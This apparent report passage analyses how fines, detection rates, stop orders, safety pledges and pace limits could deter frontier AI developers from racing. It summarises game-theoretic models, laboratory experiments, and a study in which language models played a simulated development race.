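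Replacing detection with very large fines is tempting because threatening a fine costs less than employing investigators. Becker saw this pattern in English-speaking countries of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which punished convicted offenders severely but caught few. He noted that severe penalties may make judges and juries unwilling to convict, in which case a larger F reduces k.

Mistaken sanctions also weaken deterrence. If the authorities sanction 25 per cent of developers that race but also 5 per cent of those that comply, racing raises a developer's risk of a sanction by only 20 percentage points. The fines needed in the example then rise from 24 and 64 to 30 and 80.

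A penalty that would be large enough if paid at once can be too small if it is delayed. A fine of 80 with a one-in-four chance of being imposed is an expected penalty of 20 if the developer pays immediately. If investigation and appeals take five years, a company that discounts future money at 10 per cent a year values the penalty at about 12.4 today, which leaves it in an assurance game. A start-up that discounts at 30 per cent a year values it at about 5.4, which puts it back in a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty that applies only after a catastrophe is weaker still, because the worst catastrophes would leave nobody to collect it.

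The benefits of racing can last for years. In the RAND model, A is a present value that includes future income from developing and spreading the technology. If breaking a rule gives a developer a permanent lead worth an extra 2 a year, that lead is worth 20 at a discount rate of 10 per cent. A fine that takes away the first year's extra income removes less than a tenth of this gain, though it may look like full repayment in that year's accounts. Penalties that continue until the developer gives up its advantage work better, provided there is some way to give it up.

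A penalty also deters less when the developer can't pay it in full. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) observes that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and spend too little on its safety. In the RAND example, if a developer could pay no more than 60 and faced a one-in-four chance of a sanction, its expected penalty could never exceed 15, which is too low to make restraint dominant, however large the fine.

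Shavell found the problem less serious when the law punishes carelessness than when it charges companies for all the harm they cause. Suppose an accident would cost 100, and precautions costing 10 would cut its probability from 20 to 5 per cent. If a company must pay for every accident, taking precautions reduces its risk of losing everything by 15 percentage points, so it takes them only if it has more than about 67 to lose. If it is liable only when it has skipped the precautions, taking them eliminates the whole 20 per cent risk, so it takes them if it has more than 50 to lose. For AI, this favours fining a developer for a missing safety measure over suing it after a disaster.

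Limited assets probably matter little for the largest developers, at least for fines of the size that regulators impose. Trout considered a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and judged it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft would be unable to pay. Many start-ups plausibly could not. Trout was uncertain about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money from investors. Those judgments rest on finances from 2025, and Anthropic in particular has since grown many times over. They also cover liabilities only up to $20 billion, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any company owns.

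The conclusion surprised Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and had earlier called limited assets the industry's main distortion. Trout now thinks competition matters at least as much, and guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. This is only an intuition, but a sensible one, because falling behind is a more immediate threat than a rare disaster to the survival of a start-up that loses money and depends on new investment.

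If competitive pressure is so strong that holding back while a rival races would bankrupt a developer, S falls from 34 to 0, and the gain from racing against that rival rises from 16 to 50. With a one-in-four chance of a sanction, the fine needed to make restraint dominant rises from 64 to 200. The lower threshold stays at 6, because a developer does not risk bankruptcy when its rival also holds back. Fear of falling behind is therefore a reason to cover every competitor, and only secondarily a reason for larger fines.

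Governments can require companies to hold minimum assets or buy liability insurance before they do anything dangerous. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that such requirements can improve decisions about risk, but may also shut out companies with few assets whose activities would be worthwhile. Insurance encourages care when the insurer can see what precautions a company takes, but otherwise it can discourage care. An insurer of AI developers would therefore need much the same access as a safety inspector.

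Finally, the state may not want to carry out its threat. Abraham and colleagues describe governments that increasingly intervene in AI for strategic reasons, and cite the emphasis on national leadership in the White House's July 2025 action plan. Such a government wants its developers to believe in the penalty, but once one of them has committed a breach and has a better model, punishing it could hand the lead to a foreign competitor. A developer that foresees this will lower its estimate of k. If the chance of detection is one in two, and the government would punish a national champion only half the time, the chance of a sanction is one in four. Economists call a related problem "charity hazard", in which a company takes less care because it expects the government to rescue it from its losses.

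### Fines, stop orders, profits and prison

A fine leaves a developer with whatever it gained by racing. Surrender of profits takes that gain away, but it can't deter on its own unless detection is certain, because a developer with a one-in-four chance of losing its profits still comes out ahead on average. Combining it with a fine lowers the fines needed in the RAND example from 24 and 64 to 18 and 48. The amount surrendered also rises with the gain, so legislators don't have to guess the value of a breach years in advance. But much of what a developer gains by racing is experience, talented staff and customers' habits, which a court can't order it to hand over.

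An order to stop training or selling a model acts on the race itself. If the order merely makes the developer do the safety work that it skipped, it has the same defect as surrender of profits, because the worst outcome for the developer is to end up where the rule would have put it anyway. It deters more if it costs more time than compliance would have. Suppose that a developer races against a restrained rival, and that the authority stops it before it has endangered anyone, for long enough to make it the slower of the two. It then has a 30 per cent chance of arriving first, and its expected payoff is

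0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44.

Racing against a restrained rival is worth 66 if the authority misses it and 44 if the authority catches it, so restraint is the better choice once k, the chance of being caught, exceeds about 27 per cent. A developer that is caught loses the time it hoped to gain by racing but pays no fine, so neither its wealth nor a statutory cap on fines protects it.

k is likely to differ between the two kinds of order. A company can hardly sell a model to the public in secret, so a ban on sales without prior approval should be fairly easy to enforce. Training is less visible, and by the time an authority learns of a forbidden training run, the developer may already have used the resulting model to help build the next one.

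Stop orders also hurt the country that issues them. Becker points out that a fine mostly moves money from the offender to everyone else, so society as a whole loses almost nothing, whereas most other punishments hurt other people as well. An order to withdraw a model deprives customers of the product and may set the country back against its rivals. A government that hesitates to fine a national champion will probably hesitate longer before shutting down the company's best system. Developers may therefore consider a stop order the least likely sanction, even though it would hurt them most.

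Personal liability penalizes the people who make the decisions. A fine on a company falls on its shareholders, while executives may earn more from rapid growth this year than they would lose from a penalty several years later. But executives have limited assets too, and few could pay a fine that is large compared with the value of a lead in AI. Prison doesn't depend on the offender's ability to pay, and a company can't serve an executive's sentence the way it can reimburse a fine. Becker measured the cost of prison to the offender as lost earnings plus the value the offender places on the lost freedom and consumption, which generally makes a sentence of a given length more costly for people with high incomes. But prison also costs the public money, and it may do little to deter someone who sincerely believes that losing the race would be a disaster for humanity.

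### When each developer expects the others to comply

An expected penalty makes racing less attractive to the developer that might have to pay it. If the same rule applies to its rivals, the penalty also changes what the developer expects them to do, because they have the same reason to comply.

This second effect can make a small penalty useful. In the assurance game with a catastrophe cost of 25, a developer without any law must be 64 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. An expected penalty of 4 lowers the requirement to 48 per cent. This penalty is only a quarter of the size needed to make restraint dominant, but it is enough to persuade a developer that sees a 50 per cent chance of its rival holding back. The rival makes the same calculation, so each has more reason to expect the other to hold back.

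A law can also build trust by making developers' conduct visible. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would do the same work as the outside evaluators that Amodei promised to admit, but at every developer the law covers. In an assurance game, that could change behaviour even if there were no fine for breaking the limit on racing.

Developers will judge the law partly by how the authorities treat the first company to break it. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a fine of 32 and a one-in-four chance of a sanction give an expected penalty of 8. Each developer will then show restraint only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that the other will too. If a third company openly breaks the rule and goes unpunished, the two developers might lower their estimate of k, the chance of a sanction, from 25 to 15 per cent. The expected penalty would fall to 4.8, below the lower threshold, and each developer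 would race even if it were certain that the other would comply.

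## Models of rules in an AI race

Even a penalty large enough to change behaviour does good only if the rule it enforces forbids the right conduct. In several researchers' models of an AI race, some rules do harm and others do not slow the race.

### When a ban on haste helps

A group around the computer scientist The Anh Han has developed one such model since 2019, beginning with *To regulate or not*. Two developers race through a number of steps, W, towards a prize, B. A SAFE developer pays for precautions and completes one step per round. An UNSAFE developer skips the precautions and completes s steps per round. The first to finish takes the prize, and they share it if they finish together. An UNSAFE developer also runs a risk, p_r, of a disaster in which it loses everything it has won.

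In a short race, the prize dwarfs ordinary revenue. The group's main example has a prize worth 100 for each round of the race, while the market for existing products is worth only 4, so sales barely matter. Payoffs are averages per round, which means that a prize won in two-thirds of the time is worth 1.5 times as much. If two SAFE developers earn 1 each, the four payoffs are approximately

T = 2s(1 − p_r)

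R = 1

P = s(1 − p_r)

S = 0

Both developers do better under mutual restraint than under mutual racing if R is greater than P, which requires

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

That doesn't settle what they will do. Han's group uses evolutionary game theory, in which players don't reason about their rivals. Instead, the members of a population tend to copy whoever is earning more, and occasionally try something else. In such a population, safety usually prevails if it is the better choice at even odds, that is, if R + S > T + P. Here that means

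p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two boundaries are at 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, in what the group calls the compliance zone, the danger alone makes developers careful. Below 33 per cent, in the innovation zone, developers race and are better off for it. In the dilemma zone, between the two boundaries, they would all prefer safety but end up racing. A rule against UNSAFE conduct improves matters only in this zone.

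The dilemma zone contains two of the games described earlier. T is greater than R only when p_r is below 1 − 1/(2s), which is 67 per cent in this example, so the part of the zone above that value is an assurance game.

| Disaster risk, with s = 1.5 | T | R | P | S | Game | What developers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.40 | 1 | 1.20 | 0 | Deadlock | Race |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Race |
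| 70% | 0.90 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | Assurance game | Race |
| 85% | 0.45 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 | Assurance game | Hold back |

At a risk of 70 per cent, a developer that did reason about its rival would need to be about 82 per cent sure that the rival would hold back before doing so itself. At a risk of 85 per cent, it would need to be only about 29 per cent sure.

The basic model already includes a mild penalty. In each round, UNSAFE conduct may be discovered, and the developer then earns nothing from its products in that round. In a short race the penalty makes almost no difference, even if the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, because a developer loses at most 4 in a round for which the prize is worth 100.

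The same penalty can be too strong in a race of a million rounds, where the prize is worth only 0.01 per round and nearly all income comes from current sales. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) gives the payoffs for this case. Under these payoffs, if UNSAFE conduct has a 60 per cent chance of being detected in each round, SAFE is the dominant strategy even with no risk of disaster, because a SAFE developer gets the whole market whenever its rival is caught. Yet both developers would earn more by choosing UNSAFE as long as the risk of disaster, p_r, was below about 22 per cent.

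Retaliation doesn't deter cheating in the short race. When Han's group added developers that start out SAFE and then copy their rival's last move, the boundaries did not change. By the time such a developer responds, its rival is ahead, and because the two then move at the same speed, the first to cheat still wins the prize.

### Sanctions, rewards and enforceable pledges

A sanction that slows the unsafe developer does work in the short race. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let a careful developer punish an UNSAFE rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Punishment slows the rival and, to some extent, the punisher. In the dilemma zone, this can help even when it is wasteful. If punishment brings both developers to a halt, the careful strategy has the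 advantage throughout the zone.

In the innovation zone, an efficient sanction does damage. Suppose it slows the target by 1 unit and the punisher by only 0.3. The UNSAFE developer's speed then falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the careful developer's from 1 to 0.7, so the careful one wins. Careful developers can now take over the population, although they earn only 1 each, while two UNSAFE developers would have earned 1.35 each at a disaster risk of 10 per cent. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

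Whether the innovation zone deserves its name depends on who bears the harm, because welfare here means the developers' own average payoff. If a disaster harmed outsiders as much as it harmed the developer, the zone's boundary would fall from a risk of 33 per cent to about 17 per cent. At a risk of 25 per cent, stopping the developers from racing would then benefit society, even though it would still lower their average payoff.

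Han and colleagues also tried rewards, which let a careful developer speed up another careful one. Rewards never suppressed useful risk-taking, but in the dilemma zone they were usually less effective than punishment. The researchers therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

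A regulator rarely knows which zone a race is in. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose letting developers reveal it by whether they sign a safety pledge. Before the race, each may pledge to be SAFE, and the pledge takes effect only if both sign. A signatory that breaks the pledge faces a sanction, while a developer that refuses to sign may race without penalty.

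The agreement works because the willing signatories also race if their rival refuses to sign. A developer that stays out therefore gets P, the payoff when everyone races, rather than T, the payoff for racing while others hold back. At a disaster risk of 50 per cent, it gets 0.75 for refusing and 1 for signing and keeping the pledge, so it signs. At 20 per cent, it gets 1.2 for refusing, so it stays out. The sanction is still necessary because, at a risk of 50 per cent, a developer that signed and then cheated would otherwise get 1.5 instead of 1.

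In the simulations, this arrangement reduced UNSAFE conduct in the dilemma zone without suppressing it in the innovation zone. It worked whether the injured rival or an outside institution imposed the sanction, but some developers signed and cheated when punishment was inefficient. Like a contract, the arrangement falls between voluntary restraint and binding law because developers can choose whether to join but can be held to the terms once they do.

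Such pledges would be harder to use in a real industry. Han and colleagues modelled pledges between two developers, where a refusal affects only one rival. If several developers each agreed to restraint only if all the others signed, a single refusal would release them all. The freedom to refuse is also less attractive if the developers most eager to use it are those that profit from risks to other people.

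Both papers on incentives assume that every developer competes equally with every other. When Cimpeanu and colleagues modelled a network in which a few developers had far more connections than the rest, UNSAFE conduct became much less common and there was less need for rules. They suggest that a regulator could influence a whole industry by focusing on its best-connected members. Their suggestion probably applies better to the thousands of companies that use AI than to the handful of frontier developers, which all compete directly with one another.

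Han has since acknowledged larger gaps. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing models concentrate on races in which the winner takes everything, although several AI systems may coexist and specialise. It adds that the models leave out users, who could reward careful developers with their trust or slow a reckless one by withholding it. Including either factor would weaken the dilemma, because the first developer to finish would no longer take the whole prize.

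### A safety floor that lowers safety

Frontier developers often sell their models to other companies, which adapt them for uses such as medicine or customer service. A law can bind the developer, the company that adapts the model, or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a safety standard for only the company that adapts the model can make the final product less safe than it would be with no standard.

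In the simplest version of their model, a general-purpose developer first brings the technology to some level of safety, and a specialist then raises that level. Customers pay for safety, so the product's revenue equals its final safety level, and the two companies share that revenue. Each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost.

Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each company raises safety by 0.25, because beyond that point its costs grow faster than its half of the revenue. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

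Now the government requires specialists to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The general-purpose developer can then stop investing in safety altogether, because the specialist must make up the difference. Raising safety from 0 to 0.49 costs the specialist 0.2401, and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The general-purpose developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

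A slightly lower floor reduces safety more. If the companies split revenue equally, the general-purpose developer gains by abandoning its own safety work whenever the floor is above 0.375, and the specialist then does only what the law requires. A floor just above 0.375 therefore cuts safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer ignores the floor and safety stays at 0.50. A floor of 0.50 or more can't reduce safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor reduces safety under any revenue split that gives both companies a share.

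"Weak" regulation in the paper's title means a low standard, not a small fine. In the model, penalties are so strict that neither company considers breaking the rule. The result is therefore not evidence that small fines backfire, and it doesn't show how large a fine must be to work.

The remedy in the model is to bind both companies. If the general-purpose developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must deliver 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. An informal promise would not have achieved this. Once the developer had invested to reach 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to 1, and the developer, left with a profit of 0.125, would regret having invested. Laufer and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma and suggest that it may explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

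The two companies in this model are partners, so they are not racing each other. The result still matters for laws about racing because it shows how a rule can change the behaviour of a company it does not cover. The result also depends on customers paying for safety. If they did not, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, so there would be no voluntary investment for a low floor to reduce.

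### Rules on safety and rules on speed

A safety standard that covers every frontier developer avoids this problem but may still leave them free to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares such a standard with a limit on speed. The model has three developers and covers a "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends 5 per cent of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

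A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all three stand to gain. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger at each level of capability, but it also means spending longer at that level. Gan calls the net effect the "value of a month". It is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe over the whole period. For small risks, a hazard of 1 per cent is close to a 1 per cent probability of catastrophe.

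A developer that arrives a month earlier gains in two ways. It receives its reward sooner, which is worth r, its monthly discount rate. It also improves its chance of winning the commercial prize that goes to one of the N developers. That is worth κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ measures how much a head start improves the odds and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. Against this, its haste makes a catastrophe more likely, but by only one Nth as much as if every developer had sped up together. Multiplying both sides by N shows that a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the value of a month is at least

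Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls this the racing hurdle. With three developers, r is 0.25 per cent a month, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5, so the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month. It has three parts:

- 0.25 per cent is ordinary impatience.
- 0.50 per cent arises because each developer counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds.
- 7.5 per cent comes from the contest for the prize.

A rule that set one pace for all three developers would remove the last two parts. Each developer would bear the full hazard of the shared pace, and none could improve its odds by hurrying. Together they would accept another month of delay if it reduced the hazard by just 0.25 per cent. The table shows how this difference affects behaviour and risk.

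| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One adopts the coordinated pace | 0.06% for that one, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| All three race, with 25% spent on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

One developer's restraint achieves only 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Its rivals slow down somewhat in this example, but if the prize were a smaller share of what each developer stands to gain, a little restraint by one would make the others speed up.

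The common rule is also far more drastic than anything now under discussion. It almost stops capability research and extends the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. The period ends only because the developers' computing power keeps doubling every six months. If governments would accept no more than a year's delay, the best common rule would still leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Raising every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent reduces the risk by about 21 percentage points, but the developers respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, because better safety makes haste less dangerous to them. The same safety share under a common rule on pace would bring the risk down to 4.1 per cent. Developers also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If it produced 25 per cent more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63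 per cent at their old pace, but only to 66 per cent once they speed up.

Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, such an agreement may reduce the danger but does not slow the race. Writing its safety measures into law would not slow the race either, because each developer would still gain as much by arriving early. Using a different model, Fudenberg and Koh also find that full-speed racing remains an equilibrium, even when safety research advances at almost the maximum speed of AI progress.

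Rules that make it less valuable to be first could do more. If a head start improved the odds of winning only half as much, the racing developers in Gan's model would spend 8 per cent of their computing power on capability research, and the risk would be 49 per cent. That is slightly better than the result of a fivefold increase in safety spending. In the extreme case, if every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would choose to slow to the coordinated pace. Gan notes that in practice publication is delayed, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what is published.

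*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two players deciding when to deploy AGI, likewise finds that sharing the prize weakens the incentive to be first. It also finds that well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment in advance, even when the risk is existential. Verification of research slows the race during development in this model, but makes the final stage, when one player might break away, less stable.

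### How far to trust Gan's numbers

Gan's percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent starting figure and the 18-month takeoff both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also reports a case in which racing carries a 25 per cent risk. In that case, the common rule reduces the risk to 3.8 per cent, and the racing hurdle is 1.7 per cent a month, about seven times the coordinated hurdle instead of 33 times.

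The contest matters less in that case. When the risk is 75 per cent, removing the contest alone closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. When the risk is 25 per cent, it closes 69 per cent. Both figures depend on removing the contest first. If the developers already count the whole hazard of their own research, the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap at the higher risk and 20 per cent at the lower.

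The strength of the contest, κ, is also derived from an assumption. Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then chooses the value of κ that makes this rational. Given the assumed danger, impatience and shared hazard alone can't explain such a fast race in the model, but the model can't show that real developers race for the prize. No value of κ produces the assumed behaviour if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 per cent or the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

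Gan lists further limits of the model. Each developer picks one pace for the whole period, so it cannot punish a rival that speeds up. This matters for the conclusion about pledges, because Fudenberg and Koh find that companies that can respond to each other may keep to a slower pace without any law. The model also leaves out revenue from customers, harm to anyone except the developers, and any change in how fast computing power grows. Revenue could lead developers to go slower or faster, since research uses chips that could be serving customers now but also produces the models that will attract customers later.

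### The penalty that would hold the pace

Gan does not calculate a fine, but the same parameters imply one. The calculation here extends Gan's model and applies only to a small breach by one developer while the other two keep to the coordinated pace.

By arriving a month early, the developer gains r from receiving its reward sooner and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning the prize. It also bears the extra hazard that its own research creates. At the coordinated pace, the value of a month is exactly r, and the developer is responsible for one Nth of it, so this cost is r/N. The net gain is

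r(1 − 1/N) + κ(N − 1)π/N.

With Gan's figures, that is 0.17 per cent plus 2.5 per cent, or about 2.7 per cent of the developer's stake for each month gained. The stake is the present value of everything the developer expects to get from the race, after allowing for the chance of catastrophe. For a developer with a stake of $1 trillion, the expected penalty would have to exceed about $27 billion per month gained. If the authorities caught and sanctioned one breach in four, the fine would have to be about $107 billion per month gained.

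Deterring a large breach takes a large total expected penalty. If one developer arrived after 55 months while the others took the full 69, its stake would rise by about 40 per cent, so the expected penalty would have to be around $400 billion. Arriving after 30 months would raise the stake by nearly 70 per cent. The gain per month is smaller for such a long lead because the developer is already almost certain to win the prize and its haste puts it in more danger.

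These sums assume the rivals obey, so they correspond to the lower of the two penalty thresholds in the RAND example. They don't show what would deter a developer if its rivals were racing.

The estimate is also very sensitive to the strength of the contest. In Gan's 25 per cent case, the same formula gives about 0.5 per cent of the stake per month, or $5 billion per $1 trillion. The lower risk makes racing easier to deter only indirectly. When the danger is smaller, a weaker contest is enough to explain the assumed pace, so Gan's method produces a lower value for κ. A legislator setting a fine would need to know how much a month's lead is worth to a developer, but Gan infers that figure from an assumed race rather than measuring it.

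## Experiments with races, sanctions and assurance

A laboratory experiment avoids Gan's problem because the researchers set the value of a lead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Han and a co-author, reports one that used a game much like the one in Han's models.

### A race between two people

Each participant played the part of a company racing against one other. The rules were as follows:

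- In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
- Each player earns 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 points if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which makes the average length nine rounds.
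- Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points. Players who tie get 50 each.
- A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk.

If the maximum is 60 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. A player who finishes behind keeps their round-by-round earnings however often they chose Unsafe.

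The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 finished. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. Winning the race was worth £2. After every round, players saw each other's last choice, progress and accumulated risk.

Each participant faced a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The table shows each player's expected earnings if both players stick to one choice for the whole race, and how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

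| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64.0% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 55.8% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 56.4% |

None of the three versions is a prisoner's dilemma, because the maximum risk would have to be between about 13 and 51 per cent. In the 60 per cent version, a player who had to make one choice for the whole race should pick Safe if they thought their rival was at least 68 per cent likely to do the same. In the 90 per cent version, a likelihood of 3 per cent would be enough. Yet people chose Unsafe more than half the time in both versions.

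One reason may be that players could change their minds. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe. A rival who chooses Unsafe just once wins by half a step and, even in the 90 per cent version, has only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. The rival would average about 99 points, compared with 59 for choosing Safe throughout. A player can therefore gain from choosing Unsafe occasionally in a race where choosing it every round would be disastrous. A developer bound by a limit on pace could be similarly tempted to break it slightly.

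People did not choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, contrary to the prediction the researchers made before collecting any data. In the 10 per cent version, which the researchers added later, people chose Unsafe somewhat more often. That difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that account for players' backgrounds and paired players' influence on each other. The samples also differed, with South Africans making up about 69 per cent of participants in the 10 per cent version and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. The difference in choices is therefore only weak evidence that greater danger makes people more careful.

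The rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players' general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task before the race, did not predict their choices. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later, though this pattern weakened once the analysis included the rival's behaviour.

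The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less safe, is much less certain. In a regression on race position alone, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. The expected effect appears only after rounds in which both players chose Safe, when each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048, barely significant) and a fifth in another (p = 0.113, not significant). After rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect is reversed. The researchers had not planned to test either race position or the rival's last move, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

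No version of the experiment included inspections or penalties, and players could not make agreements. The setback is a little like a fine that takes everything, but a player could avoid it by losing the race, whereas a fine for breaking a rule would apply to the loser too. The researchers suggest that later experiments test monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns.

### Language models in the same race

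In August 2026, Han's group published *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), in which each of seven language models played the two-company race against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent.

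GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 per cent. But when Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move, the rival's previous move carried 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Only Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people in this respect, at 51 per cent.

People also varied far more than copies of any one model. The researchers sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play. Human participants produced all 11, while Claude Opus 5 produced two. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. This was closer to the payoff-maximising choices than what people did.

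Two of the models also played races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. There is no clear trend, and the test could not have isolated the effect of extra competitors because adding companies also changes the payoffs. A round in which everyone chooses Safe gives each company 1 point when there are two companies, 0 when there are four, and −0.2 when there are five. Each combination of model, risk and group size was tested in only ten races.

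In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33 per cent) than when it was leading (20 per cent), which fits the idea that falling behind encourages haste. But the pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as more willing to take risks. Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because Unsafe choices move a company forward faster, so the leaders include many players that were already choosing Unsafe.

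This sensitivity to the prompt is one reason the results are weak evidence about companies. Describing the executive as very adventurous rather than very cautious raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk were almost uncorrelated with behaviour in the race.

A model may also play the game without understanding it. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The stronger models may well do better, but the researchers did not give them the same test. Even a model that understood the game perfectly would not have to satisfy investors or risk losing a business, as a real developer does.

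### Agreement without trust

The economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran a cleaner test of group size, using a many-player assurance game, in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). In groups of 14 to 16, students each chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Everyone earned more when the lowest number in the group was higher, but each player also paid a cost that rose with their own number.

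Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. As in any assurance game, players had reason to choose a low number only if they feared that somebody else would.

That fear was enough to drive the students' choices down. In the first round, nearly a third of the 107 students chose 7 and only two chose 1. After each round the students learned the lowest number in their group, and those who had chosen higher numbers lowered their choices to limit their losses. By the tenth round, 72 per cent chose 1.

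The payoffs help explain why. If a student is choosing between 7 and 1, and expects that either all the others will choose 7 or at least one will choose 1, the student should pick 7 only if the first outcome is more than 50 per cent likely. In a group of 15, that means each of the other 14 must be at least 95 per cent likely to choose 7, if they decide independently. In a pair, the other player need only be 50 per cent likely to choose 7. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs settled on 7.

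The race among frontier developers has more than two players but far fewer than 15, so neither result applies to it directly. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that choosing a high number cost nothing, the great majority of students chose 7, although a common interest had not been enough to get them to do so before.

### Punishment by other players

Players gained nothing by letting the others down in the number game, but they did in the game that Fehr and Gächter (1999) studied in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2000. They put 112 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including the contributor. Each contributed token therefore left its giver 0.6 tokens worse off but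 paid the group 1.6 tokens in total.

This is a prisoner's dilemma with four players. Each player gets 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. Someone who keeps all their tokens while the others contribute gets 44, and a lone contributor gets 8.

The students played ten rounds like this and ten with an extra stage, in which they saw what each member had given and could pay to punish one another. Each punishment point took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token and ten points cost 30. Some groups kept the same members throughout. Others changed at random every round, so punishers in those groups were unlikely to benefit later from having punished someone.

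| Average contribution, out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
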